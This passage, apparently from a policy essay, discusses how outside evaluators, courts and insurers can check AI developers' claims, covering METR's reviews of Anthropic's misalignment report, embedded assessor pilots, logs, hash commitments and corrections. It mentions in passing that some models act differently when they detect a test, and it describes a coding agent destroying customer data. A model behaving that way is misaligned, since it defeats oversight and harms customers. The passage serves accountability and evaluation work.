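Changes in how people use a model can have a similar effect. If database jobs are 5% of the coding agent's work at release, its loss rate is about 0.7 in 10,000 and statement B is true. If they grow to 10% within a year, the rate rises to 1.2 in 10,000 and the statement becomes false, even though the agent has not changed. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good test result may not predict how they will behave for customers.

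A checker should therefore run two tests. The first runs the archived version under the conditions the developer described, to find out whether the claim was true when it was made. The second runs the current version on customers' current work, to find out whether the claim is still safe to rely on. If an agent passes the first test but fails the second, the developer should correct the claim, but the result doesn't justify accusing the developer of lying.

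### Who can check

| Checker | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers whom the developer invites | Unreleased models, internal tests and sometimes staff | The developer sets the terms |
| Independent researchers | The public product and any records customers share | They rarely have logs or old versions |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | The law may not cover ordinary failures, and few officials have the expertise |
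| Courts, through discovery | Relevant internal records | They act only after someone sues |
| Insurers | What the developer discloses to get cover | They have little claims history and no general duty to publish |

Independent researchers can do much of the checking when customers hold the evidence. Hospital researchers used patients' records to measure how well Epic's sepsis model performed in practice. A large company that runs the coding agent on its own systems could check statement B the same way.

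Outside testers are better placed to check for dangerous abilities, but even they may be unable to confirm that a model lacks one. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because doing so required harder tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. This kind of check can find contradictions in a developer's figures but is less likely to find omissions.

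Insurers would have a financial reason to be sceptical of developers' claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear security which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they meet minimum rules. An AI insurer could similarly charge less to a developer whose claims had passed an outside test. But it would need enough data on past losses to set a sensible price, and it may prefer to exclude the riskiest uses from cover.

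These checks all come too late for harm that occurs before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long argument that the risk from misalignment is low. The argument rests on eight numbered claims, including that the company's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

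They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

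The disagreement about reasons matters to anyone relying on the conclusion. If a model is safe because it is not very capable, the next model may be unsafe. Good safeguards would offer more lasting protection.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its reasoning more than its underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

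METR has reached mixed conclusions about other parts of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

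A court would find these problems by asking, as in *Omnicare*, whether the speaker had the basis that a reasonable reader would expect. It would miss them if it considered only whether Anthropic's conclusions were correct.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026) makes a broader objection to this kind of checking. She argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants investigators to produce and publish much more evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. Her argument is strongest for broad claims such as "the risk is low". Statement B is narrow enough to check now, though publishing the evidence would help with it too.

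### What outside assessors may see and publish

When Anthropic announced better access for evaluators on 15 October, Jurkovic and colleagues had already agreed to do their review, and they did not have that access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

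A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much like an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and discussions with approved staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
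| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about removals | Whether important findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and notes that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. He says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own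 researchers and compares it to contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's restrictions. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and covers the computing costs, but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce will also publish what extra access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

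Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and Nightingale researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

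Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Better access doesn't answer this criticism. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. This doesn't discredit its reviews, which have been fairly critical. But a court should give more weight to such an evaluator's criticism than to its approval, and a developer should not be able to use a favourable report as a complete defence.

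These pilots at OpenAI also focus on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None is set up to measure how often an agent destroys customers' data, so someone else would still need to check a claim like statement B.

### Records that make a check possible

Someone checking statement B two years after release would need four kinds of record:

- **Logs** of which version ran each task, which tools it used, and what it deleted or restored.
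- **Archived versions** of the model, with the instructions, tools and filters that went with each one.
- **Test results**, including failed and abandoned tests, with enough detail for someone to repeat them.
- **Incident reports** that give the date the developer learned of each failure and any published claim it contradicts.

Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where software standards require traceable documentation throughout a product's life. They argue that such records reduce liability for responsible developers, citing nuclear research that involved judges, lawyers and insurers. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that AI developers would benefit, because careful records help a developer only if it acted on what it found, and otherwise hurt it.

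Developers may also be worse off without records. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would let courts hold missing records against a developer, and European courts will be able to presume that a product is defective when its developer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

Archiving models and task records is mostly inexpensive. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and 50 million task records of 20 kilobytes each take up one terabyte. Protecting archived models from theft is a more serious cost, though models in use need that protection too.

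Privacy is a better objection, because a coding agent's logs can contain passwords, customer lists and medical records, and keeping them for years creates a target for criminals. But checking statement B doesn't require most of that content. A log can record that the agent deleted 4,000 rows from a database and that someone restored them an hour later, without recording what was in the rows. The developer could keep these event records for all customers, and full transcripts only for reported incidents and for a random sample of customers who agree. Chatbots are harder to check this way, because nobody can tell whether medical advice was dangerous without reading the conversation.

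Developers also object that their records contain trade secrets. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, the company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. The concern is legitimate, and sharing such details could also speed up a dangerous race.

However, developers can keep evidence from competitors and still show it to outside reviewers. METR saw the redacted evidence and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, METR (2026) used nonpublic evidence and assessed the redactions. Courts can similarly limit who sees a document or appoint a neutral expert. The public then has to trust the expert, which is the problem Cotra describes, but that is better than trusting the developer alone.

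### Proving which version was tested

A developer with perfect records could still give a tester the wrong model. A cryptographic commitment makes this harder. On release day, the developer runs the model's file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different string, and nobody has found a practical way to make a different file with the same string. Two years later, a court's expert can hash the archived file and compare the result with the published string. Publishing the string reveals no trade secrets.

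A developer can also commit to a claim that it wants to keep confidential for now, such as a detailed version of statement C:

commitment = hash(claim + random number)

The random number stops a competitor from hashing "5%", "6%" and so on until one matches. When the developer later reveals the forecast and the number, anyone can check that the forecast hasn't changed.

A commitment proves only that a file or a sentence is the same as before. It leaves several things open:

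- The developer may have served customers a different model. An outside tester could compare the two models' answers during the sales period, or secure hardware could sign a record of which file it had loaded.
- A matching model can behave differently with other instructions, tools or filters, so the commitment should cover those files too.
- The developer may have made ten secret commitments to ten forecasts, planning to reveal only the one that turned out right. A public register that accepts one commitment for each claim and release would prevent this.
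- The claim may be false. A developer can commit to an invented test result as easily as to a real one.

The developer could also lose or delete the file, leaving nothing to check the string against. A commitment therefore works only if the developer is required to keep the file. Ideally, an independent custodian would also hold a copy.

### Correcting a claim

Suppose the developer publishes statement B in March. By 1 June, its logs show 150 losses in a million tasks. The developer should publish a dated correction that gives the old and new figures, the versions and uses affected, the evidence, and what customers should do, such as make daily backups. It should keep the original claim available and send the correction directly to every deployer, since few people reread a system card.

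When METR expected Anthropic to revise its February report because of a survey error, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and told readers to start with the original. If a developer instead replaces a web page without notice, a customer who relied on the old version may be unable to prove what it said.

The developer's speed also matters, because at 50 million tasks a year, an agent with this loss rate destroys data about 20 times a day. If the developer waits until 1 July, customers will suffer around 600 more losses, some of which they could have prevented with backups.

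Correcting a capability figure should not cancel the developer's liability for earlier harm. A customer who lost data in April relied on the original figure, which the developer did not correct until July. For losses in June, the customer can also argue that the developer knew the figure was wrong and carelessly left it in place.

After July, the developer's liability depends on who was harmed. A new customer who read the correction can't claim to have relied on the old figure. An existing customer who received it and still made no backups may recover less. But that customer bought the agent because of the original promise, so the developer should at least let them cancel and refund the unused part of the subscription. A patient whose allergy records the agent deletes never received either the original figure or the correction, so her claim should not shrink because the clinic received the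 correction.

Developers may delay corrections if lawyers can use them as admissions of fault. The federal rule that generally bars the use of later warnings to prove earlier negligence should reduce that fear. It should protect the correction but not the test results behind it, which a plaintiff needs to show what the developer knew and when. Courts and regulators could also reduce fines and punitive damages for a developer that promptly corrected its claims, while still making it compensate people who had already suffered losses.
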